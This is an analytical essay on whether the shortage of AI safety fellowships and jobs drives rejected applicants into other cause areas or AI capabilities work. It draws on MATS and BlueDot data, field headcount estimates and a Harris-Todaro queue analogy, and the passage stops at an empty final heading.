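# Whether scarce AI safety jobs push people into other causes or into AI capabilities work

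## The question and the terms it depends on

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Newcomers usually try to enter it through a fellowship, a fixed-term and mostly paid programme supervised by an experienced researcher or policy specialist. Fellowships and employers reject far more people than they accept. Many applicants come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct careers and money to where they do the most good. EA also directs people to work on pandemics, farm animals and global poverty. Other applicants have programming and mathematical skills that AI companies pay well for. Rejected applicants therefore have other options, and the question is whether the shortage of posts pushes people into other causes or into making AI more powerful.

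One such applicant, an undergraduate, asked for advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post called *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*. The student had read many papers, done some machine-learning research on robustness and security, and applied for many fellowships and summer research positions, but been accepted to none. Someone rejected this often has roughly five options: apply again, take an ordinary job, move to another problem such as biosecurity, join a team that makes AI systems more capable, or start something independent.

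Several replies advised building skills elsewhere and trying again later, and trying again sometimes works. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes rejections from two other fellowships, Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship, and then from eight of the nine research groups its author applied to at MATS, one of the best-known AI safety fellowships. The ninth group accepted the application. *Stop applying and get to work* describes how its author prioritized applications for about seven months in 2025, then began working independently by offering free help to existing projects. Commenters pointed out that people with children or student debt cannot easily do the same.

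People also combine these routes. One commenter organised mentoring programmes and led a research project part-time because they lacked the savings to do it unpaid full-time. A survey that recorded only main occupations would count someone like that as having left the field.

### Safety, capabilities and cause areas

An AI safety role is a paid job or fellowship whose main purpose is to reduce serious harm from advanced AI, through research, policy, security or support work. Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more commercially useful. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, is a clear case, and so is hardware design. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an engineer, Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster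 and cheaper. Commercial work also counts. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in "go-to-market" roles, which bring products to customers.

A single job can meet both definitions, because one goes by purpose and the other by effect. This can easily happen at a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions dependably makes it less likely to do something dangerous, and also makes it a better product. A security specialist who protects a model from theft keeps it away from criminals, and also guards the company's most valuable property.

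The number of safety staff depends on how safety work is defined. For Mint's early 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It used broad criteria, including people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff". Anthropic replied that the figure of 119 for its own staff was far too low because all its key teams do safety work. The company has an obvious interest in a high number and offered none of its own, but its objection has some merit. A classification drawn up for other purposes can count the same people as AI developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes a role as AI development if it needs specialised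 skills and contributes directly to building AI systems, including by fine-tuning them. That definition would presumably cover a researcher who fine-tunes a model to refuse requests for weapon designs.

A cause area is a broad problem that people devote careers or donations to, such as AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare or global health. Some cause areas address existential risks, which are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks, is usually counted among them because an engineered pathogen might do either. Animal welfare usually is not, because factory farming causes vast suffering but doesn't threaten human survival. For someone who came to AI safety out of fear of extinction, biosecurity is therefore a closer substitute than animal welfare, which doesn't address that fear. Someone who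 came through EA's wider concern with neglected problems might consider either.

Spillover means moving into another cause area or into capabilities work because no AI safety role was available. A former applicant who now works on pandemics counts as an example only if the lack of a safety role caused the move.

### Four links that can each fail

The claim that scarce jobs cause spillover holds only if all of the following are true:

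1. More people apply for AI safety roles than there are places.
2. Some of the people turned away leave the field for good.
3. Some of those who leave enter another cause area or capabilities work.
4. They would not have done so had an AI safety role been open to them.

The surplus of applicants is the easiest of these to document. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, reports acceptance rates below 3 per cent at many research fellowships, but also that many fellowships have unfilled places. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact work, says that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, only a small fraction of whom have what the employer wants. A person can therefore be rejected for a place that stays empty, and funding more places would not by itself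 help that person.

It is harder to establish that someone has left for good, because people can be rejected from fellowships and still work in the field. One of the people who answered the undergraduate had applied for every advertised AI safety fellowship and scholarship for at least five years and won none, but was by then advising decision-makers at major technology organisations on AI safety. People who do leave may become software engineers at a bank, and so join neither another cause nor an AI developer. Someone who joins a capabilities team may have wanted to all along. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies can pay staff millions of dollars and that safety organisations cannot match this, so some people who leave for such salaries would probably have done so even if they had a safety job.

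Spillover is the product of these shares, so it is sensitive to each of them. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 people turned away leave the field, 60 of those 300 enter another cause or capabilities work, and 30 of those 60 would have stayed in AI safety if offered a role. Spillover is then 3 per cent of rejections (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5). If all 60 would have moved even with an offer, spillover is zero, but data on where people ended up would be the same.

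### Counterfactual effect and replaceability

The counterfactual effect of a job, a programme or a rejection is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The applicant who got into MATS on the ninth attempt already had a place on a master's course in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and wanted the fellowship as a faster way into the field. On that account, the applicant would have entered AI safety anyway, so acceptance only saved time, and a ninth rejection would have caused a delay but no spillover.

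80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety roles. Many of those people would have joined the field anyway, so the courses can't be credited with all of their careers. If the courses made each of them about 10 per cent more likely to join, BlueDot would be responsible for nearly 100 of those careers. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

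Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same job about as well. Suppose someone rejected for an AI safety job joins a company's pretraining team. If the company had an equally good second choice, hiring this person barely speeds up AI progress, though AI safety may have lost a worker. If the second choice was much weaker, the company gains the difference between the two. The same reasoning applies to safety jobs. 80,000 Hours reports that the best candidate for an AI safety job is often significantly better than the second-best. If so, the person hired is hard to replace, and the field loses less than it seems to by turning away the runner-up.

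Replaceability also limits what better selection can achieve. If a programme with fifty places admits someone it would otherwise have rejected, it has to reject someone else, who then faces the same five choices. The number of people rejected falls only if the programme adds places.

### How many people work in AI safety

The two most repeated figures for the number of people working on AI safety, about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, both come from Stephen McAleese. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he estimated how many people at each organisation worked on AI safety and corrected the numbers when readers objected, lowering the figure for the research organisation Epoch, for example, from ten to four. His total was about 300 people in technical research and 100 in governance and other non-technical work. In a later discussion, *What happened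 to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he said that the number of technical researchers grew by 28 per cent a year in his model, and that he suspected academia was growing faster than the new EA organisations.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* repeats the exercise and estimates that there are roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time-equivalent workers. McAleese searched for organisations with an AI research tool and visited their websites. Where an organisation also did other work, he guessed what fraction of its staff worked on safety. His counts err in both directions. He put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at ten people, but a researcher there thought 18 was closer for technical staff alone. He put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. One copy of the technical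 list includes Apart Research twice, once with ten workers and once with forty.

The count is least certain for frontier AI companies. McAleese's technical list gives Anthropic 40 people, about a third of what Glass.ai found some months later. BlueDot's figure is even harder to reconcile with the others. If nearly 1,000 of its former students hold full-time AI safety roles and the whole field had 1,100 workers in 2025, about nine in ten of those workers would have taken its courses. Growth since 2025 explains some of this, but BlueDot probably defines AI safety roles more broadly, or the 2025 count misses many people, or both.

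*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes how a contractor for MATS spent several weeks that spring trying to find every AI safety organisation and determine or estimate its headcount and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. MATS had not released the results when the notes appeared, and they may not be public yet. The count left out the contractor's own job. The contractor also found one man listed in a senior position at four organisations, because he had funded many of them, and had difficulty deciding how to treat a programme for young researchers that devotes between 10 and 25 per cent of its effort to AI risk.

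AI safety probably had somewhat more than a thousand full-time workers in 2025, and has more today. That is small compared with the number of people trying to enter the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the workforce McAleese counted in 2025, not counting the applicants who were rejected. The field is smaller still compared with the rest of the AI job market. CSET's classifier found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between January 2010 and February 2026. That figure counts postings rather than workers and covers sixteen years, but a technically trained person whom AI safety turns away still has plenty of other AI jobs to apply for.

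### Evidence that would test the claim

The obvious test is to follow rejected applicants for several years and record what they do, but hardly any programme has done this. Even a complete follow-up would need a comparison group. Accepted applicants are on average stronger candidates than rejected ones, and perhaps more committed, so the two groups would have had different careers even without the fellowship.

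A better comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, uses only the applicants closest to the admission cutoff. If a programme ranks its applicants and admits the top fifty, numbers 41 to 50 and numbers 51 to 60 should be much alike, except that the first ten received an offer. If the rejected group later works in biosecurity or on pretraining teams more often than the accepted group, the rejection is the likely reason. If both groups do so equally often, rejection made no difference to the outcome, however many of them moved. The accepted group could also move into capabilities work more often, since a fellowship may make its graduates more attractive to AI companies.

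*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance, and that reviewers facing thousands of applications have little time for each. Luck therefore plays a large part in decisions near the cutoff. Although this is bad for applicants, it makes it easier for researchers to study the effects of rejection by comparing people who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed.

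Fellowships don't fit this picture exactly. MATS has no single cut-off because each research group picks its own people, so a study there would have to compare applicants within a group or use a waiting list. Someone who narrowly misses one fellowship may get into the next, and the comparison then measures the effect of one programme rather than a field-wide shortage. People who have moved on to other work may also be the least likely to answer a questionnaire from the programme that rejected them. That would cause non-response bias, where those who answer a survey differ from those who don't, and the study would undercount the departures it is meant to measure. Public career records could fill some of the gaps.

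Sample size is a further difficulty, since a single fellowship has only a handful of applicants near its cutoff and a study would have to pool several fellowships. Some of the data already exists. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a review of rejection letters from more than twenty organisations, separates "near misses", whom a programme would have taken if it had more room, from applicants who need more training, applied to the wrong track or were never likely to succeed. A few programmes already send their near misses a different letter, so they must know who these people are. The review also mentions a shared applicant database in preparation, though its author is unsure whether data-protection law permits one.

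## Hiring in 2025 and 2026: many applicants, few hires

One AI safety organisation reports that 670 people applied for a single special-projects post. Others have left posts open for months despite hundreds of applications. Many employers in the field would rather leave a post empty than hire someone who falls short of their minimum standard. As a hypothetical example, if 300 people apply for a post and on average one applicant in 500 meets the standard, the chance that none of them does and the post stays open is 0.998 to the power of 300, or about 55 per cent. Another 300 applicants of the same quality would cut that chance to 30 per cent, while 300 weaker ones would hardly change it.

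### Acceptance rates at fellowships

The best-known fellowship figures for 2026 come from *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and outsiders cannot check most of them. The acceptance rates below 3 per cent, and the finding that at least a few governance fellowships took fewer people than they had room for, come from the author's own research, which she had not published when the review appeared. She gives no source for the same claim about technical fellowships, or for her forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. She had been around AI safety for only four months, and warns that much of her material comes from a few organisations, especially MATS.

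If every programme accepted 3 per cent of applications, 2,000 fellows would imply about 67,000 applications in a year. The real total is probably lower, because MATS, for one, accepts a larger share. The fullest count is in MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an unsigned analysis hosted outside the organisation's website that looks like an internal working paper. For the summer 2026 programme, 2,203 people applied. A language model screened out the 212 who clearly fell short, then graded the rest on research, technical and personal skills. The last stage, in which applicants choose individual research groups, had 804 people. The groups assessed 519 of them further, usually through a work test or an interview, and put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7 per cent of applicants, and waitlisted the other 63.

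An acceptance rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. MATS reports accepting 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, but the second figure rises to about 7 per cent without those who did not finish every stage. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), an applicant to the following programme, gives 8 per cent, though only from hearsay. Differences of this size between two programmes may therefore come only from different ways of counting.

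### The shortage of supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they wanted to hire and what stopped them from hiring. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and included non-profits, companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, so the findings on governance are based on fewer people. The result is a summary of impressions, with no count of how many interviewees held each view.

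The main finding was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors. Juniors need regular help choosing questions, designing experiments and noticing when a project is no longer worthwhile, and one senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. More funding can pay juniors' salaries, but it can't quickly produce experienced supervisors. Employers therefore look for people who can work almost unsupervised from the start, which most recent graduates can't do. The shortage also prolongs itself, because unsupervised juniors take longer to become senior researchers.

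Employers find it hard to judge from an application whether someone can work independently. The interviewees most trusted their own experience of working with the candidate, or a strong recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they knew. They learned little from ordinary academic references, because professors praise nearly all their students. A fellowship lets employers observe a candidate for longer, which is partly why so many people want fellowships. But some interviewees thought a three-month project was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

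Internal headcount limits also stopped some large organisations from hiring more people, even though they had the capacity to take them on. Frontier AI companies recruit heavily from their own engineers to build safety measures into products, because those engineers already know the company's systems. Outsiders can't practise this work because it depends on code and models that only the companies have. An applicant could reasonably conclude that the way into some safety roles is to take an ordinary engineering job at a frontier AI company first, and that job may well be capabilities work.

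AI is raising the hiring standard further. Some teams at frontier AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had changed completely in three years, and that AI agents now write entire features. Experienced engineers notice when the agent's code is badly designed and tell it how to fix the problem, while junior engineers more often accept the code and somebody has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected that, within two years, people who start new lines of research would become more valuable to them than people who run experiments quickly within an existing one.

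These are forecasts by employers. MATS published a similar study in 2024, and later told a reader that it had not formally assessed how well that study had held up. MATS also has an interest in the finding that fellowships are a crucial route to jobs, because it runs a fellowship and asked for donations in the same article.

*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* offers another explanation for the selectivity. It is by someone who applied for several safety jobs in 2022 without success and later ran hiring at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It says that employers elsewhere expect to spend the first few months training a new hire, while AI safety organisations don't have to, because so many applicants can contribute almost at once. If so, safety organisations would lower their standards if good applicants became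 scarcer. If the limit is a shortage of supervisors, they would leave posts empty instead. The posts that stay open for months fit a shortage of supervisors better, but each explanation may hold for different jobs. The evidence from MATS is mixed. It accepted only 27 per cent of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 programme, so plenty of researchers are apparently willing to guide a fellow for a few months, but MATS evidently did not think most of them suitable. Guiding a fellow is also a smaller commitment than managing an employee.

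### Research, policy, operations and grantmaking

The surplus of applicants is largest in junior research. Of those who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 76 per cent chose the track for experimental work on AI models, alone or together with other tracks. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, research is short of managers, who don't have to be outstanding researchers themselves, and of information security specialists. Nearly half of the jobs at frontier AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills, yet very few programmes teach them to people entering AI safety.

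Policy work has formal barriers that research mostly lacks. Someone who wants to influence American policy usually has to live in or near Washington, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how rules get made, and that people learn this mainly by working in government. The review found 15 to 20 governance fellowships, and its figure of several hundred people completing them each year is a guess. Its findings on policy are the least certain of those for any part of the field, because the most thorough public account of what employers want dates from 2023. The MATS figures suggest that policy places are at least as hard to get as research places. MATS made offers to 17 of the 445 people who chose its policy and strategy track (3.8 per cent) and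 to 107 of the 1,683 who chose the experimental one (6.4 per cent). Applicants could choose several tracks, so some people appear in both counts.

Operations staff manage contracts, finances, recruitment and events. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they want programme managers who already know it. For senior posts, they tend to find either junior people who are committed to AI safety or experienced managers who are not. An empty senior post can hold an organisation back, because a good head of operations may allow it to take on several more researchers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many such posts attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations. The evidence for this is anecdotal, and at least one hiring manager disagrees, reporting 20 or more apparently qualified candidates in every round. Part of the problem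 is that people usually learn about the field on fellowships, most of which select for research ability, so a good administrator may have no way in except through personal contacts.

Between 30 and 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, deciding which projects receive philanthropic money. Together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They don't have time to examine every promising proposal, and foundations find it difficult to hire more of them. People disagree about how much experience the job needs. 80,000 Hours describes it as a job to move into after years of work in an area, but one grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, started straight after graduate school. Foundations can also expand only so fast, and some have already grown quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's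 technical AI safety team tripled. Grants pay for many of the field's other jobs, so a shortage of a few dozen grantmakers may limit how many of those jobs exist.

Programmes turn away many junior technical researchers while employers search for security engineers, senior managers and people who know how government works. A rejected researcher can rarely move directly into one of those jobs.

### From acceptance rates to a person's chance of entry

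Most people apply more than once, so their chance of being accepted somewhere is higher than a single programme's acceptance rate. If ten programmes each accept 3 per cent of applications and decide independently, someone who applies to all ten has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.97^10). It takes 23 such applications to reach an even chance.

The Apollo Research recruiter reasoned in much the same way as an applicant in 2022. The applicant planned to apply to five or six organisations and estimated a 5 to 20 per cent chance at each, and about a 50 per cent chance of at least one offer. A 12 per cent chance at each would give roughly that overall figure if the decisions were independent. The applicant reached several final rounds but received no offer.

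Programmes' decisions about the same applicant are correlated, because programmes look for similar things. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* (2026) divides applicants to the experimental track into fifths by their second-stage score. Research groups included 0.9 per cent of the lowest fifth and 28.7 per cent of the highest in their ranked lists, against an average of 8.7 per cent. Part of this gap arises because MATS used the score to decide which applicants reached the groups. But among applicants who did, those with higher scores still tended to appear on more groups' lists.

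Such differences lower the average chance of at least one acceptance. Suppose, for example, that one applicant in ten has a 21 per cent chance at each programme and the other nine have 1 per cent, so the average is still 3 per cent. After ten applications, the strong applicant has a 91 per cent chance of at least one acceptance and each of the others has under 10 per cent. The average across all applicants is 18 per cent instead of 26 per cent. In the extreme case, where all ten programmes would choose the same people, applying to ten is no better than applying to one, and the figure stays at 3 per cent.

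MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* (2026) reports that, in the last stage, applicants who chose between three and five research groups had an 18.7 per cent chance that at least one would rank them. Those who chose more than twenty groups chose 26 or 27 on average, which would imply a chance of about 75 per cent if groups decided independently. The actual figure was 23.2 per cent, even though these applicants had much higher scores. They may have put less work into each application, and the groups differ in what they want. But the gap is so large that the groups' decisions must overlap a great deal, and further applications within one programme seem to add little after the first few.

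Different programmes would all reject the same people if they wanted the same ability and measured it perfectly. The Apollo Research recruiter thinks that job interviews in the field are mostly accurate, and that in every case the person who got the job was clearly the better fit. Fellowships seem to select less accurately. MATS (2026) compared information from applications with mentors' later ratings, and found that the applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the year. A timed coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. These comparisons cover only people who were good enough to get in, which makes any test look weaker than it is. Even so, they suggest that luck plays a considerable part in selection, which makes a second attempt worthwhile.

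Returning applicants do better on average than first-time applicants. About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that research groups ranked 15.2 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants. Some had presumably improved. Others may have reapplied because they had nearly succeeded, while weaker applicants gave up, so the figures don't show that trying again would help everyone.

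Repeated applications also make the number of rejected people look larger than it is. Suppose ten fellowships have 100 places each and receive 3,333 applications each. Together they send out 32,330 rejections. If the same 3,333 people applied to all ten, and each place went to a different person, 1,000 of them got in and 2,333 did not. That is about fourteen rejections for every person left without a place. An applicant's average chance of getting in is 30 per cent, slightly better than the 26 per cent that ten independent 3 per cent chances would give, because anyone who receives two offers has to decline one and somebody else gets the place. As long as programmes refill declined places, their agreement about which applicants are best changes who gets in without changing the total.

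*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that 21.5 per cent had done at least one other fellowship, so the forecast for 2026 may count some people twice. Nobody has published a count of how many different people apply to AI safety programmes in a year, so it is impossible to say how many get into none.

### Why more places can mean more rejections

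A model from development economics gives a reason to doubt that more places would leave fewer people rejected. In 1970 the economists John Harris and Michael Todaro tried to explain why people in poor countries kept moving to cities where many were already unemployed. In their model, city jobs are scarce and pay a fixed wage that is higher than the farm wage. Anyone who moves to the city gives up the farm wage for a chance of the city wage. People keep moving until the chance of a city job, multiplied by the city wage, equals the farm wage. If the city wage is twice the farm wage, this happens when half the people in the city have jobs. With 1,000 jobs, 2,000 people live there and 1,000 are unemployed. If the government creates another 500 jobs, the odds improve and more people move, until there are 3,000 in the city and 1,500 are unemployed.

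Harris and Todaro wrote about migration, so applying the model to AI safety is only an analogy. People would apply for a fellowship as long as their chance of getting in, multiplied by what a place is worth to them, exceeds what the application costs them. The number of applicants then settles at

applicants = places × (value of a place ÷ cost of applying).

If a place is worth about 33 times the effort of applying, people stop applying once the acceptance rate falls to 3 per cent. At that rate, 100 places attract 3,333 applicants, of whom 3,233 are rejected. Doubling the number of places to 200 raises applications to 6,667 and rejections to 6,467, so 100 more people enter AI safety and 3,234 more are turned away.

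The main burden of applying is time. yeedrag spent 22 hours on the MATS application, including 13 on questions for particular research groups and three on a work test, and received no offer. At the following summer's acceptance rate of 5.7 per cent, someone who knowingly spends 22 hours on an application must value a place at about 390 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work. That is plausible for a paid fellowship that can lead to a career. Later applications take less time than the first, since many programmes ask similar questions and yeedrag mostly reused the answers written for MATS. In the model, the queue gets longer when applications take less time.

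The number of places has increased. Anthropic began its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and by 2026 had taken more than 200. MATS (2026) has moved to three programmes a year to train more people. Applications have also increased, though unevenly. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications for five successive programmes, the last of them in summer 2026. The final increase, of 71 per cent, coincided with a new procedure in which applicants approached research groups only after the first two stages, which may have made it easier to complete an application. These numbers are compatible with the model, but also with the simpler explanation that more people have become worried about AI.

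MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in 2022 to about 5 per cent in recent summers, so the rate is not constant. The model could explain the fall if the fellowship had become more valuable to applicants, or if people took several years to hear about it. But because the model can explain both a stable rate and a falling one, it is difficult to refute with one programme's figures. A better test would compare several fellowships before and after they added places, during a period when concern about AI and the state of the job market stayed roughly the same.

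Recruitment also lengthens the queue. In May 2026 a former Google employee posted on LinkedIn urging people who had lost their jobs to consider AI safety. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* reports 27 requests for a call within 24 hours, many of them from people who knew little about the field. By July at least five people had applied to BlueDot's courses as a result, and one had won a place on a security programme. Losing a job has the same effect in the model as a fall in the farm wage, because it reduces what people give up by trying something else. Programmes also encourage rejected applicants to rejoin the queue. Nearly all the rejection letters collected for *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* advise the recipient to apply again.

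The analogy is weakest where the model treats all workers as alike. Its employers choose at random, so everyone in the city has the same chance. AI safety programmes choose by ability, and an applicant who knows their chance is under 1 per cent has little reason to apply because the number of places has doubled. The queue would then grow more slowly than the model predicts. But many applicants can't tell how they compare with others, particularly if they only ever receive a standard rejection letter. The supply of interested people is also limited, and some would apply however poor the odds because they think the work matters more than anything else they could do. If enough people are like that, extra places would let more of them in, and rejections would fall.

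Not every kind of new job would have this effect. Another hundred fellowships for recent graduates might attract thousands of applications, while a hundred posts for senior security engineers might attract few and stay unfilled. And if there are too few supervisors, funders can't create a hundred good junior research places just by paying for them.

Most fellowship applicants also give up less than Harris and Todaro's migrants, who leave the farm before they know whether the city has work for them. They can apply in the evenings while keeping their job or finishing their degree, so a rejection leaves them where they were. But some applicants, including experienced professionals, have left stable jobs to look for AI safety work. They need another income soon after a rejection, so they are more likely than students or people still in work to move to another cause or to an AI company because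 they can't find a safety role.

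## What became of people admitted to BlueDot's course and to MATS

The most complete records of where people go cover those admitted to a programme. BlueDot traced the participants of one of its courses two years later, MATS has surveyed its former fellows more than once, and Chris Clay compared the careers of people from nine fellowships. None of these covers rejected applicants as a group. Admitted people presumably find safety work more often than rejected ones, so the share who stay in the field is probably higher than it is among everyone else. The share who move into capabilities work could be higher or lower than among everyone else, because AI companies also want the people whom fellowships select.

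The records are still relevant because graduates have to look for jobs in the same small field after the program, and many don't get the one they wanted. What they do next gives some idea of how people behave when no AI safety role is open to them.

### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

In 2022 BlueDot Impact made offers to 342 of the 450 applicants (76 per cent) for the second run of its course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. MATS accepted less than 6 per cent of its applicants in 2026. Participants in the BlueDot course read set texts and discussed them in groups. The course was meant to motivate them to work in the field and help them find a way into it.

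BlueDot's staff judged that 18 of the 342 people were already working on AI safety when they applied, based on application forms that asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in AI safety and career plans. The staff sent out a survey in January 2024 and also searched people's LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They found 123 people doing such work roughly full-time, which is 36 per cent of the 342, although BlueDot gives 37 per cent.

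Searching for everyone is better than relying on a survey alone, since someone who ignores an email may still have a public profile. But the search was for a motive, and a person can take almost any job at a frontier AI company with safety in mind. BlueDot did not publish a breakdown of the 123 by employer or type of work, so some of them may be doing what others would call capabilities work. The search could also miss people who write nothing about their work online.

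The 342 people were all offered a place, but BlueDot did not know in 2022 who came to the sessions or did the reading. Some may have dropped out early or never started, and any of them who later joined an AI safety organisation still count among the 123.

BlueDot divided the 105 additional people into two groups. In their applications, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, because they had either other plans or none. BlueDot compared those plans with what they did later, read their survey answers, and judged that most of the 20 would not be in AI safety without the course, though its conclusion credits the course with all 20. The other 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety and had a rough idea of how to get there. Based on their survey answers, BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them.

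By BlueDot's own account, the course therefore redirected at most 20 of the 105, or 19 per cent. That is about twice the 10 per cent that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot's courses as a whole. The 19 per cent figure could be too high, because the field was growing fast between 2022 and 2024, and people with no interest in AI safety at the start had many other chances to become interested. The other 85 matter less for spillover than they seem to, because they had set out for AI safety before the course began, and many would probably have tried another route if BlueDot had turned them away.

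That leaves 219 people, or 64 per cent of those with offers, whom BlueDot did not find working full-time on AI safety. It has not published where they went. They may include students, part-time researchers, software engineers who took the course out of curiosity, people who now work on pandemics and people who train models for a living. BlueDot could partly answer this from its application forms, which record who wanted a safety career in January 2022. It could count how many of the 219 had wanted one and look up what they do now. Those people would resemble the rejected applicants much more than the 123 found working full-time on safety do.

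### The MATS survey of 2024

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 35 (49 per cent) had a job or internship in AI alignment or control (control means preventing harm from AI systems that may not share their developers' aims). Another 21 (29 per cent) did alignment research independently, one (1.4 per cent) worked on AI capabilities, and the other 15 were doing something else.

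The figure for capabilities work is less certain than it looks. The published 1.4 per cent is one respondent in 72, but three alumni chose the "capabilities" option. Two of them described pretraining work at Anthropic, and the third described safety startups. Pretraining is capabilities work even if the person doing it joined Anthropic out of concern about AI risk, while founding a safety startup usually isn't. The count is one, two or three, depending on whether it is based on the published percentage, the job descriptions or the boxes people ticked. Capabilities work could also be undercounted, because someone whose job is both safety and capabilities work might tick "alignment", and nobody would notice unless MATS had asked for a description of that job too.

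We also can't conclude that a shortage of safety jobs led two people to work in pretraining, because their job descriptions don't show whether they had wanted safety roles. To find out, MATS would have to ask people which jobs they had applied for and which other offers they had.

Of the surveyed MATS alumni who answered about their publications, 78 per cent thought these possibly or probably would not have happened without the fellowship. Ten per cent of alumni said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. MATS says its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't aim for every hire to be someone who would otherwise have stayed out. This emphasis on speed is similar to BlueDot's split, with 85 people accelerated and 20 redirected. If most fellows would have entered the field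 anyway, rejecting similar applicants would mostly delay them.

### What the missing answers could hide

A single case in a sample of 72 gives only a rough idea of the true share. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95 of 100 random samples. For one case in 72, the interval runs from 0.04 to 7.5 per cent, and for three cases, from 0.9 to 11.7 per cent.

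These intervals assume that the respondents were a random sample of alumni, but alumni chose whether to respond. If the 72 respondents were 46 per cent of alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not respond. The lowest possible share for a category assumes that none of those 85 belong to it, and the highest assumes that all of them do. For capabilities work, which had one known case, the share could be anywhere from 1/157 (about 0.6 per cent) to 86/157 (about 55 per cent).

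| Occupation in 2024 | Among the 72 who answered | Lowest share of all 157 | Highest share of all 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment or control job | 35 (49%) | 22% | 76% |
| Independent alignment research | 21 (29%) | 13% | 68% |
| Both of these together | 56 (78%) | 36% | 90% |
| Capabilities, counting one case | 1 (1.4%) | 0.6% | 55% |
| Capabilities, counting three cases | 3 (4.2%) | 1.9% | 56% |

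Most alumni of the first four programmes had probably stayed in AI safety, at least if independent research counts. For fewer than half of all alumni to be in the field, no more than 22 of the 85 who did not answer (26 per cent) could be in it, compared with 78 per cent of those who answered. A gap that large is possible but would be surprising.

The low figure for capabilities work could much more easily be wrong because of non-response. About 16 alumni would have to be doing such work for the share to reach one in ten. One to three are already known, so the other 13 to 15 would have to be among those who did not answer, making up 15 to 18 per cent of that group. That could easily happen if alumni in pretraining jobs preferred not to tell an AI safety fellowship about their work, though people with demanding safety jobs ignore questionnaires too.

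MATS could narrow the range considerably by doing what BlueDot did and looking people up on LinkedIn. Checking all 85 would take one person a few days. Most of those who had moved to another field would be easy to classify, but people at frontier AI companies would be hard to classify if their job titles don't show what they work on.

### Later figures from MATS

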